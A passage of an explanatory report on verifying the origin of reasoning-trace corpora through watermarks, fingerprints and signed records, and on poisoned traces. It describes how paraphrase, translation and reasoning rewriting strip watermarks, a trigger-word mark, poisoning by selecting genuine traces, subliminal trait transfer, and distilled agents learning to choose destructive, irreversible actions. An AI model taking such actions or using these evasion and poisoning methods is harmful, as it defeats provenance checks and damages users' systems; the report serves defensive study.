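Anthropic says that in code its watermark mostly affects arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments. In Meta's figures, the signal per token is also weaker in text that must be exact. Plain TextSeal scored a median of 4.8 on 400-token explanatory answers, or 1.2 per hundred tokens, while the Gumbel-max traces scored about 0.4 per hundred. The models and temperatures differed, so the comparison is loose, but mathematical reasoning seems to carry about a third as much evidence per token as ordinary explanation. But a typical trace in the experiment was at least six times as long as those answers, so it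 carried more evidence in total.

Detection is less reliable on short traces, and it also varies by language. In the multilingual test of GPT-OSS-20B, Sander and colleagues detected 53.6% of the English outputs, which averaged 292 tokens including the reasoning, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They detected 83.3% of the Arabic outputs, which averaged 457 tokens, but only 51.0% of the Japanese outputs, which were the longest, averaging 475. They attribute the differences to entropy.

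Another comparison found a larger loss on mathematics. In *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a dozen existing watermarks on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They measured each one's AUC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one (50% is guessing). SynthID-Text scored 87.6% on continuations of web pages, 83.1% on AIME problems and 74.2% on GSM8K, whose easier problems probably need shorter solutions. Green lists fell much less, from 98.8% on web pages to 98.2% on AIME and 94.1% on GSM8K.

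The SynthID-Text figures are somewhat suspect. The model's accuracy on AIME fell from 70.0% to 52.3% with that watermark, but a scheme that leaves each token's probability unchanged on average shouldn't lower accuracy by nearly 18 points. An unusual setting or a faulty implementation may explain the figures.

### What filtering, cutting and editing leave

Filtering traces by whether the final answer is correct damages the watermark least, because the filter doesn't alter the traces it keeps. It also can't cause a false alarm, because the answer to a problem doesn't depend on the watermark key.

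Truncation removes signal in proportion to the tokens lost. At 0.2 nats per token, the first 1,000 tokens of a trace would have a $z$ of about 4.1 and a p-value near 1 in 40,000. Keeping only the final answer would leave much less signal. Rawat and colleagues measured R1's final answers at about 300 tokens, which at the same entropy would give a p-value of only about 0.01. An answer that restates finished reasoning probably also contains fewer free choices than the reasoning did, which would weaken the signal further.

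A buyer with many shortened traces can still pool them. If $n$ traces are equally long and equally well marked, their combined $z$ is $\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single trace. A hundred traces with a $z$ of 2.2 each would therefore reach 22, or somewhat less after the tester removes repeated phrases. Pooling can show that the batch contains marked text, but not which traces carry the mark.

Reformatting also spoils the scores of the tokens just after each change. If each score depends on the four preceding tokens, changing a random 5% of the tokens leaves 77% of the scores intact, and the test needs about 1.7 times as much text to reach the same confidence as it would with unchanged text. Changing 30% of the tokens raises that to 35 times as much. Layout changes usually do less harm than random ones because they cluster around headings and formulas and leave long stretches of prose intact.

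Paraphrase and translation damage a watermark more because they replace whole sentences. Liu and colleagues tested this on ReasonMark, their own watermark, which uses green lists with one token of context. They had DeepSeek-V3 paraphrase and translate continuations of web pages. The last column below is an estimate that assumes marked and unmarked scores follow normal distributions with equal spread.

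| Change to the marked text | AUC | Estimated detection at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 65% |
| Random deletions, insertions or synonyms | Above 93.5% | At least 17% |
| Translated into Chinese and back | 82.6% | 4% |
| Paraphrased | 70.5% | 1% |

At an AUC of 70.5%, a threshold strict enough for screening would miss nearly every paraphrased text. Under the same assumption, pooling a hundred paraphrased texts would give a $z$ of about 7.6, so a buyer might still detect the watermark in a large batch. Schemes with longer contexts should do worse, because a paraphrase rarely leaves five tokens in a row unchanged.

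Translating text without translating it back removes essentially all of a token watermark, because none of the original tokens remain. Translation may also add a new watermark. Anthropic confirms that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark, because Claude chooses every word.

Summarising combines the damage of truncation and paraphrase. Scores survive only from phrases the summary copies exactly. With a context of four tokens, a copied phrase of ten tokens yields six scores, and a phrase of four yields none.

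Anthropic expects some of its own watermark to survive light editing, but none to survive a complete rewrite. On its help page, it warns, in effect, against relying on a negative result for text that someone has heavily edited, paraphrased, translated or mixed into other writing.

### Rewriting reasoning in the student's style

A developer may replace the teacher's reasoning for reasons that have nothing to do with watermarks. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, an October paper by an independent researcher, describes a way to learn from models whose operators hide the full reasoning. It keeps the teacher's answer and writes new reasoning that leads to it, in the style of the student's own model family:

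1. Wang took 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from the student's family, and removed the reasoning.
2. A Qwen model, the generator, learned to reconstruct the missing reasoning from the prompt, the answer and any tool calls.
3. A second model, the critic, learned to tell real Qwen reasoning from the generator's.
4. The two trained against each other for five rounds.
5. The generator then wrote several candidate traces for each of the teacher's answers, and the critic chose the most convincing one.

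GPT-6.1-SOL scored each trace from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be real Qwen reasoning. Genuine traces averaged 0.66, the generator's traces 0.68, and those the critic chose from four candidates 0.82.

Wang then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 examples of coding work by Claude Fable 5, one with Fable's own reasoning and answers and the other with the same answers but rewritten reasoning. The copy trained on rewritten reasoning solved 68.3% of the problems in HumanEval+, a programming test, and the other copy solved 64.6%. On MBPP+, a similar test, the scores were 59.5% and 52.4%, respectively.

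The advantage is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because Wang trained each student only once. The HumanEval+ score of the student trained on Fable's own reasoning dropped to 33.5% partway through training and then recovered, so the final 3.7-point difference is weak evidence. The MBPP+ result is stronger, since the student trained on rewritten reasoning scored higher at all five checkpoints. Poor rewriting greatly reduced performance. With answers from GPT-6.1-SOL, the student scored 3.7% on HumanEval+ when an older method reconstructed the reasoning, compared with 59.2% when TraceForge did.

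Wang did not test watermarks, but the procedure would remove any watermark in the teacher's reasoning, because the generator generates every token of the new trace without access to that reasoning. Only the teacher's answers and tool calls could still carry a watermark, and in a coding corpus these are largely code. In a variant, Qwen3.8-Max also writes a new answer to go with the new reasoning, which removes any remaining watermark. Wang reports that this variant performed about as well but gives no scores for it.

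Rewriting reasoning traces during curation is a more serious threat to watermarks than deliberate removal. If training on rewritten traces produces a better student model, developers will rewrite them as a matter of routine, without intending to hide anything. A corpus labelled "Fable 5" could then contain Fable's answers but none of its reasoning.

### Finding a marked passage in a longer text

Some curation leaves a marked passage inside unmarked text, for example when an editor rewrites most of a trace but keeps one long calculation. The unmarked tokens add noise but no signal to a test on the whole text. If $w$ of the text's $n$ tokens are marked, the test's $z$-score is proportional to $w/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling $n$ with $w$ fixed halves the score.

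TextSeal avoids this dilution by searching for the passage. It divides the text into windows of 64, 128, 256 and more tokens, each overlapping the next by half. It ranks the windows by total score, calculates p-values for the highest-ranked ones and selects the one with the lowest. It then blanks out that window and repeats the search on the rest of the text, finding up to five passages in all.

Searching many windows makes a low p-value more likely by chance, so the program raises the p-value to compensate. A text of 12,000 tokens has about 730 windows, and the program multiplies the best window's p-value by that number. Sander and colleagues also run the ordinary test on the whole text and a test that combines several windows, then take the lowest of the three p-values and multiply it by three. In total, a single window's p-value is multiplied by about 2,200, which turns $10^{-8}$ into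 about $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

The search was tested on unmarked Wikipedia text with 400-token marked answers inserted. The test on the whole text was no longer significant at the 0.01 level once the text exceeded about 4,000 tokens. The search still gave a p-value below $10^{-4}$ at 12,000 tokens, where only 3.3% of the text carried the mark.

Scattered passages are harder to find. When the researchers split the 400 tokens among separate places in an 8,000-token text, the search succeeded with up to three pieces but failed with five pieces of 80 tokens each. The penalty grows with the number of possible combinations of windows. A text of that length has about 490 windows, which gives roughly 19 million ways to choose three and more than 200 billion ways to choose five.

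The marked answers were explanatory prose generated at a temperature of 1, which makes the watermark easier to detect. At 0.2 nats per token, a passage of mathematics in a 12,000-token trace would need to be about 1,700 tokens long to reach the same $10^{-4}$, even if a test window matched the passage exactly.

A mixed corpus is easier to search than a mixed document because each trace is already in its own row. A tester can test each row and multiply its p-value by the number of rows. A typical SynthID-Text trace from Meta's experiment, placed among 220,000 others, would still have a corrected p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

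### Watermarks designed for reasoning models

Three recent schemes treat reasoning as a special case, but none would let a buyer test ordinary reasoning traces. The general watermarks that mark every token are more useful for that.

ReasonMark leaves the reasoning alone and marks only the answer that follows. Liu and colleagues worry that a watermark could disturb the model's logic while it thinks. Their program picks out the most influential words in the reasoning and condenses them into a single direction in the space of word meanings. While the model writes its answer, each green token's logit rises by

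$$\delta = 1.5 + 3.0\,s$$

where $s$ measures how closely the token's meaning matches that direction. The mark is therefore strongest on words that suit the argument. The tester needs neither the reasoning nor the direction and simply counts green tokens.

Qwen3-32B scored 69.9% on AIME with ReasonMark and 70.0% without it, and the detection AUC was 99.95%. The worry behind the design looks exaggerated, since ordinary green lists lowered the score by only 0.8 points on the same problems. ReasonMark also leaves the reasoning unmarked, which is the most valuable part for a buyer of reasoning traces. It would suit a corpus made with the first version of TraceForge, which keeps the teacher's answers and replaces the reasoning.

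Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes within the Reasoning*, argue instead for marking the reasoning rather than the answer. They compared the reasoning and final answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics. The reasoning used a wider range of tokens and varied more between attempts, while the final answers had very low entropy. This supports their choice, although a bare final answer leaves less choice of tokens than the full written answers that ReasonMark marks.

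Their scheme, BiCoT, doesn't put a mark in the text, however. It trains the model so that its internal state points in a secret direction $v$ at certain influential tokens, which in mathematics are mostly digits. The training penalty is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[M_t\,\lVert \bar h_t - v\rVert^2 + (1-M_t)\,(\bar h_t\cdot v)^2\Bigr]$$

where $\bar h_t$ is the internal state at token $t$, scaled to length 1, and $M_t$ is 1 for the influential tokens and 0 for the rest. The first term pulls the influential tokens towards $v$, and the second keeps the others at right angles to it.

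The owner checks a suspect model by sending it prompts and reading the probabilities it assigns to selected tokens. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Lu and colleagues detected every marked model, and 94.6% of them after parameter compression. The test is meant for stolen or modified copies of a model. It can't be used on a file of traces or on a service that returns only text.

*R-CoT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tests a model, but with a secret trigger word. It uses reinforcement learning to make the model add unnecessary checking steps whenever the prompt contains "thgirypoc", which is "copyright" spelled backwards. The extra steps appeared in at least 99.8% of responses to prompts with the trigger and in none without it. After further fine-tuning, they still appeared in more than 95% of responses to prompts with the trigger.

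The absence of false alarms is limited evidence, because Zhang and colleagues measured it by giving the marked model prompts without the trigger, not by giving the trigger to unrelated models. Their check also uses a system prompt designed to bring out the extra steps, and another model might follow that prompt too. Customers who collect traces would never send the trigger, so their traces would not contain the mark.

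## What a positive or negative test proves about the source

A negative result means little until the tester knows whether the named model would have left a mark. If a buyer tests a corpus labelled "Claude Fable 5" for Anthropic's watermark and finds nothing, the seller may have lied, but Anthropic gives several innocent explanations. Claude may have written the text before Anthropic turned the watermark on for that model, or at unusual sampling settings. The passages may also be too short or too heavily rewritten. A tester can also use the wrong key. Anthropic's key detects nothing in text from Gemini, although Google's watermark works in much the same way.

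### Which models leave a mark

Anthropic publishes the most detailed list of watermarked models. In December 2026 it named 19 Claude models, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, whose text is watermarked worldwide. For almost all of them, this includes text obtained through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Google has marked Gemini's output since 2024, according to *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026). OpenAI's coverage is narrower. It applies to eligible output in the European Union, and API customers anywhere can opt in, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

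| Operator | Marked text | Main gaps for someone collecting traces |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 Claude models, worldwide | Text from before marking began; six older models at non-default settings |
| Google | Gemini | Gemma, its open-weight family, when others run it without a mark |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU | API output without an opt-in; most use outside the EU; GPT-OSS |
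| Mistral | Its assistant, Vibe | API and Studio output without an opt-in |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No commitment under the EU's code of practice | R1 and the open Qwen models, which anyone can run without a mark |

The date of a trace matters as much as the name of the model. In mid-September, Bergmann reported that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 already carried the watermark and that Anthropic's other supported models would follow. Fable 5 now carries it too, but a trace it wrote in July has no mark. In the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, the dates given by Moonshot employee Randy Xia put K3's release on 15 July, a month before Anthropic announced its watermark. Any Fable text in K3's training data was therefore unmarked, so a radioactivity test can't settle the accusation.

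Mixed corpora such as Solace 1.0 Omni have several of these gaps at once. Even if every label is right, a tester with all the companies' keys might find no watermark in most rows.

Anthropic promises a watermark in "all generated text" from supported models, which should include any reasoning that Claude shows. But it doesn't mention reasoning separately, so a buyer of reasoning traces has no explicit assurance that they are watermarked.

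#### Open weights

The models used to generate most public reasoning corpora produce unmarked text unless the person running them adds a watermark. A sampling watermark is applied by the program that draws the tokens and isn't built into the published weights, so anyone who downloads R1 can run it without one. They can also add a watermark with their own key, in which case a positive test would point to them rather than DeepSeek.

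Marks placed in the weights don't solve the buyer's problem. The marks Gu and colleagues trained into models disappeared from the output after further fine-tuning, and BiCoT's marks can't be tested on a file of traces.

### When a missing mark counts as evidence

A negative result can still be strong evidence if the seller has made specific claims. Suppose the seller states that Fable 5.2 wrote the traces in December at default settings and that nobody has edited them. Every long trace should then carry a mark. If the test detects the mark in half of such traces, the chance of finding no mark in any of 20 traces is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. The buyer can reject the seller's account but can't tell which part is false. The seller may have used another model, or used Fable 5.2 and then had the traces translated.

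The evidence is much weaker when the buyer doesn't know whether the watermark was on. Let $m$ be the probability that it was on, $d$ the share of marked traces that the test detects, and $n$ the number of traces. If the label is true, the probability of detecting nothing is

$$P(\text{nothing} \mid \text{true label}) = (1-m) + m\,(1-d)^n$$

Suppose the label names an OpenAI model, and the buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the seller opted in to watermarking. If the label is true, the probability of a completely negative result is then at least 80%, however many traces the buyer tests. If a false label would also have produced no detections, a buyer who was 80% confident in the label beforehand should still be about 76% confident after a completely negative result.

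### The European rules

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their text watermarks to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated. According to the European Commission, this duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems launched earlier have a transition period. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible.

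Signing the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is voluntary, but the transparency duty applies whether or not a company signs. Companies that sign can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't must convince the authorities that their own measures are adequate.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.AI. Those four may comply in another way, so their absence doesn't prove that their services leave text unmarked.

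The Code requires both a signed record and a watermark for files that can hold metadata, such as PDFs and Word documents. Plain text has nowhere to store metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens is exempt because current methods can't mark it with even basic reliability. Most reasoning traces are far longer than that, but many final answers and solutions to easy problems are not.

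The rules were designed to help people recognise AI-generated content, and they give a corpus buyer only part of the information needed to trace a text to its model. A provider has to let people check whether its own system generated a text, but it doesn't have to reveal which of its models did. The Code encourages providers to name the system and the company in a file's metadata, and makes the model's version number optional.

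The duty also falls on providers of AI systems, not on developers who publish only a model's weights. These developers can sign the Code voluntarily, and the Code encourages signatories that provide models to build in watermarking. It is less clear whether the duty applies to someone who runs open weights privately to generate text for a dataset.

The Code favours marks over records and model habits. Providers may also log or fingerprint their output, but neither is enough on its own. The Code uses "fingerprinting" to mean storing a condensed description of each output for later lookup, not studying a model's style. Detection from a model's habits comes under "forensic detection", which Bontcheva and colleagues considered too immature to meet the Act's requirements. They were judging the general task of recognising AI-generated content, so their conclusion doesn't rule out a narrower comparison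 between a corpus and fresh traces from the teacher model the corpus names.

### Who can run the test

A buyer who knows that a corpus should be marked still needs access to a detector. Anthropic promised a detection service "soon" when it announced its watermark in August, but in December the service was still in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act. Companies that buy training data are not among the eligible groups.

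Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, observed in late November that most people couldn't test for the mark. OpenAI is also starting with researchers. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

The Code generally requires detectors to be free and open to anyone who might see the content, but it allows providers to limit the test for plain text to verified experts until the test becomes more reliable. One reason is that a weak result could mislead people without specialist knowledge. Bontcheva and colleagues also recognise that uncontrolled access to a detector may compromise the security of the mark.

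A buyer could ask an eligible university or independent researcher to run the test. Under the Code, the provider must supply the result on request as a digitally signed file, with a hash of the tested text, an identifier for the detector and the time. The buyer could recompute the hash to confirm that the result belongs to the file for sale. The signature would keep the seller from inventing a result, but the result would be no more certain than the watermark test.

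People may reuse a corpus for years, so old marks have to remain detectable. Providers must make sure that any replacement detector can still find earlier marks. If they close a detector without replacing it, they must give it to the authorities.

A tester who doesn't know where a text came from currently has to approach each company separately. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier. They can use a common interface that sends a text to the right detectors, build a shared detector, or add a public signpost to the text that shows which detector to use. A signpost would be especially useful for a mixed corpus, because it could show which company's test to run on each trace.

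### Hidden reasoning

The seller of a closed model's traces may never have had the original reasoning, which is another problem for a watermark test. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that closed models usually hide their reasoning, unlike open-weight models. Customers of closed models often receive a summary instead, so a corpus that carries such a model's name may contain summaries, or reasoning that another model reconstructed from the answers.

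OpenAI treats the full reasoning as protected. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes this reasoning as the model's internal record for working through a task, and warns that extracting it can help others reproduce the model's abilities. OpenAI explained its defences in a November report, *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The API now discards protected reasoning when someone edits an earlier message in the conversation. If these defences work as well in practice, few sellers could have genuine GPT-6.2 Astra reasoning to offer.

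In OpenAI's experiment from the same report, student models learned more from exact traces than from summaries, so a dishonest seller can profit by presenting summaries or reconstructions as exact traces.

O'Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning because users pay for those tokens and need to see them to notice when an agent is going wrong. Hiding the reasoning also makes fingerprint tests harder, because a buyer can't get fresh traces from the teacher to compare with a corpus. Rawat and colleagues' method failed on all seven of R1's students when they gave it only R1's final answers.

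#### Testing the reasoning and the answer separately

A corpus may combine a teacher's genuine answers with someone else's reasoning, as TraceForge's does. Suppose each answer has 400 marked tokens and would score six standard deviations above chance on its own. If 3,000 tokens of unmarked reasoning come before it, the score for the whole trace drops to

$$6 \times \sqrt{\frac{400}{3{,}400}} \approx 2.1$$

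Pooling a hundred of these traces raises the score to about 21, which is overwhelming evidence that the corpus contains marked text, but none of the reasoning came from the teacher. The tester can avoid wrongly attributing the reasoning to the teacher by testing it separately from the answers. If the teacher marks the reasoning it shows, marked answers with unmarked reasoning would suggest that the reasoning was reconstructed.

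A provider may also alter reasoning traces before the customer receives them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh et al., 2026) studies this as a defence against distillation, rewriting a teacher model's traces either to make them less useful for training or to embed a verifiable mark. A trace could thus come directly from the named company and still differ from what the model originally wrote.

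### What a positive result shows

A positive result means that someone using the key probably helped produce the text. It doesn't show that the model wrote all of it or worked out the ideas. Anthropic states that its test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

Developers use models to clean up reasoning traces, so a watermark can identify the model that rewrote a trace instead of the one that did the reasoning. If R1 solves a problem in Chinese and Claude translates the solution into English, the English trace carries Claude's watermark, but the reasoning is still R1's. Light proofreading leaves a much weaker signal because Claude mostly copies the existing words.

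Even when Claude wrote the whole trace, the watermark doesn't show what the prompt asked for. If Claude were asked today to invent reasoning for a finished answer, as in the prompts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, that reasoning would carry a genuine watermark.

The mark may not identify the exact model either. Anthropic describes its test as estimating whether Claude partly wrote a text, not which version of Claude did. If all the versions share a key, a seller could have the smaller Haiku 5.5 write the traces, label them Fable 5.2 and pass the test. A separate key for each version would prevent this. Without separate keys, the buyer has to look for differences in style, which are harder to find between closely related models.

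The watermark contains no information about the customer or the conversation. A positive test can't show who obtained the text, whether they had permission to train on it, or how many people handled it afterwards.

UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* reports that researchers have shown text watermarks can be both removed and imitated, and a European Commission study of text marking (2026) includes difficulty of forgery among its criteria for reliability. The p-value doesn't account for imitation, because it only measures how likely a match is to occur by chance, and a forger creates the match deliberately.

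### Marks that students pass on

A corpus can test positive for a teacher model's key even though the teacher never processed it. Gu and colleagues found that a student model may inherit a faint form of the teacher's watermark and reproduce it in the text it generates.

The pooled score alone can't show this. The table below compares three invented corpora of 1,000 traces each. The score of 6 for a marked trace is close to the typical score of a Gumbel-max trace in Meta's experiment.

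| Who wrote the 1,000 traces | Average score of a trace, in standard deviations | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| The marked teacher wrote all of them | 6 | 190 |
| The marked teacher wrote 50, an unmarked model the rest | 6 for the 50, 0 for the rest | 9.5 |
| A student with an inherited mark wrote all of them | 0.3 | 9.5 |

The last two corpora have the same pooled score, with a p-value of about $10^{-21}$, but their individual traces score quite differently. A tester who flags every trace with a p-value below one in a million should catch about 45 of the teacher's 50 traces in the mixed corpus, but would probably flag no traces in the student's corpus.

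A faint signal spread evenly over a corpus is still ambiguous. It could mean that the teacher wrote every trace and someone then paraphrased them all. To confirm or rule this out, the tester needs other evidence, such as the seller's original files or a comparison with the student's style.

Inherited marks should be a smaller problem for watermarks with long contexts, such as the published version of SynthID-Text, because student models learn these watermarks poorly. The problem may still grow, because developers now train models on web pages and datasets that contain marked text, often without knowing it.

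### Testing many keys and many corpora

Every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. A tester who doesn't know the teacher may try every available key on every corpus in a collection. With $M$ keys and $K$ corpora, that makes $MK$ tests. If each test has a false positive rate of $\alpha$, then

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) \le MK\alpha$$

This inequality is the basis of the Bonferroni correction. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 1%, the tester divides 0.01 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for each one.

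Suppose a tester tries 12 keys on 40 unmarked corpora, which makes 480 tests. With a threshold of 0.01 for each test, about five would be positive by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 99.2%. The Bonferroni threshold is

$$\frac{0.01}{12 \times 40} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

A p-value of 0.0001 would be convincing if the tester had planned only one test. Here it does not meet the threshold, because the lowest p-value among 480 unconnected results could be that low nearly 5% of the time.

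The correction remains valid when the tests are related, for example when two corpora share some traces, though it may then be stricter than necessary. It raises the threshold from 2.33 to 4.10 standard deviations. Since the score of marked text grows with the square root of its length, the tester needs only about three times as much text to reach the higher threshold.

Testers have to count every attempt, including the ones they don't report. Someone who tests the whole corpus, then only the mathematics, then only the longest traces, and publishes the lowest p-value has run at least three tests. The same problem arises when many buyers work separately. If a thousand of them each test one unmarked corpus at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about one will get a positive result and may not know about the others' negative results.

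A tester can make this correction only if the detector returns a p-value or its operator publishes a false positive rate. The Code requires providers to measure error rates on texts of different lengths and kinds, but it sets no maximum rate and doesn't require a p-value with each result. A buyer who has checked 480 combinations and is told only "watermark detected" can't tell whether the result is due to chance.

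## What a verified origin says about poisoned traces

A buyer can confirm that the named model wrote a corpus and still train a student on poisoned traces, because authorship is only one of three separate claims involved in screening. The other two are integrity, which means that nobody altered the traces afterwards, and safety, which means that training on them won't teach the student anything harmful.

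| Evidence | Authorship | Integrity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Strong for a long trace from a marked model | Weak, because it survives small edits | None |
| Fingerprint | Moderate for a corpus, weaker for one trace | Weak, because small edits barely change style | None |
| Signed record | As good as the signer's word | Strong, because any change breaks the signature | None directly, but the signed prompt may reveal a problem |

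A watermark depends on how a program picked the tokens, and a signature depends on which characters the provider signed. Neither depends on what a model would learn from the trace. Anyone with an account can ask a watermarked model for solutions that skip a safety check or contain a subtle flaw, and if the model complies, its traces carry a genuine watermark. Someone who wants to poison a corpus therefore has a good reason to generate the traces with the same model named on their label.

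### Genuine traces that harm a student

Genuine traces can also do unintended harm. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt gave only the problem, while the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. They kept only traces with correct final answers and trained a copy of the same model on each set.

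The student trained on ordinary traces scored 95.1% on MATH-500, almost the same as before training, while the student trained on traces written towards a known answer scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, the first student scored 71.7% and the second 44.4%. The same model wrote both sets of traces, nobody altered them and every final answer was right, so neither a test of origin nor an answer check would have detected the problem.

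Most of the harm came from the instruction rather than the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the student scored 90.7%. In the harmful set, 47.4% of traces stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% of ordinary traces. An auditor can measure this rate without training a model, but it works better as a warning about a whole corpus than as a filter for individual traces, since many sound traces also state the answer early.

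A signed prompt would be more direct evidence because it would contain the answer. People seem to collect such traces, judging by the prompts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading every trace may not reveal a problem either. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible link to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated their design:

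1. A system prompt (standing instructions to the model) tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, leaving 10,000 examples.
4. A copy of the original model trains on those examples without seeing the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask this student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts and 100 answers to each.

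In the wolf experiment, wolves appeared in 8.9% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers before training. With the default system prompt and the most favourable training setting, they appeared in 50.4% of the student's answers after training.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) write in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that subliminal learning also occurs with code and chains of thought. In the early experiments, it appeared mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. Blank and colleagues explain this with steering vectors, fixed lists of numbers added to a model's activations. A prompt about loving cats acts much like adding such a vector, and a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar one. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Other models represent the same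 preference with different vectors, so the numbers should affect them less.

#### What later studies changed

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. The wolf student's rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they evaluated it with an empty system prompt, and to 19.9% with one naming ChatGPT. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small set of added ones (LoRA). Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA.

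Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, contradict part of this. They produced the effect while training all the parameters, and they found transfer between different models. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open research models, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
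|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the target animal. A shared base model thus greatly increases the risk but is not required for it. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so they may overstate the risk in ordinary distillation.

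To locate the signal in the numbers, Tang and colleagues also replaced each number with a random draw that preserved only how often the biased teacher used each one. The new sequences retained 40–92% of the effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore a slight imbalance in number frequencies across the whole dataset, which nobody could find by inspecting one row at a time.

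The imbalance doesn't have to come from a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal by choosing which uniformly random numbers to leave out of its training, as they report in a preliminary note from November, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. If the same works with reasoning traces, a seller could poison a corpus by selecting among genuine, signed traces. Nobody appears to have tested this.

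#### Unsafe habits in agents

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) reports a similar result with a dangerous habit instead of a harmless favourite animal. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 150 tasks that called for deleting something. The model then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files. A filter discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it, which left 64 to 245 plans in each of three runs.

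On ambiguous tasks, students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of that increase came from the terse style of the plans. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, still chose a destructive action in 6.9% of trials. In a simulation that carried out the actions, 33.9% of the biased students' episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control.

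The effect ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across the three runs. It was also weaker between model families. The rate for a Qwen student of the Llama teacher rose from 16.2% to 25.5% on average, but in one of three runs it fell.

Dang and colleagues then had another model inspect the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed only one plan, and the students' average did not fall. The researchers suspect that the earlier filter may carry the signal, because it removed the biased teacher's plans for some prompts more than others. If so, the students could learn the habit from the overall selection of plans even if each remaining plan was harmless on its own.

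#### Why the author still matters

If a trait can pass through harmless-looking traces, the buyer needs to know which model wrote them. A buyer who knows the teacher can test it and can identify the students most at risk, which are those that share its base model. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks, and treating the record of which model taught which as part of a model's safety documentation. If someone later discovers a flaw in the teacher, a buyer with reliable labels can remove that teacher's traces.

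The model's name alone isn't enough, because the cat-loving teacher is the ordinary model with one extra instruction in its system prompt. Its text would carry the ordinary watermark, and only a record that included the system prompt would show the instruction. A fingerprint test can show that a teacher was retrained, but not whether the retraining made it harmful. A simple classifier perfectly separated the deletion-prone teacher's plans from the original Llama's, but the control teachers wrote in the same terse form as the deletion-prone one.

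Researchers are also looking for defences that don't require knowing the trait in advance. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents one, STIFLE, which identifies and blocks a subliminal trait. So far its developers have tested it on one 7-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA. The method assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks, so it may miss a backdoor, which appears only after a trigger.

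### An audit of 50,000 traces

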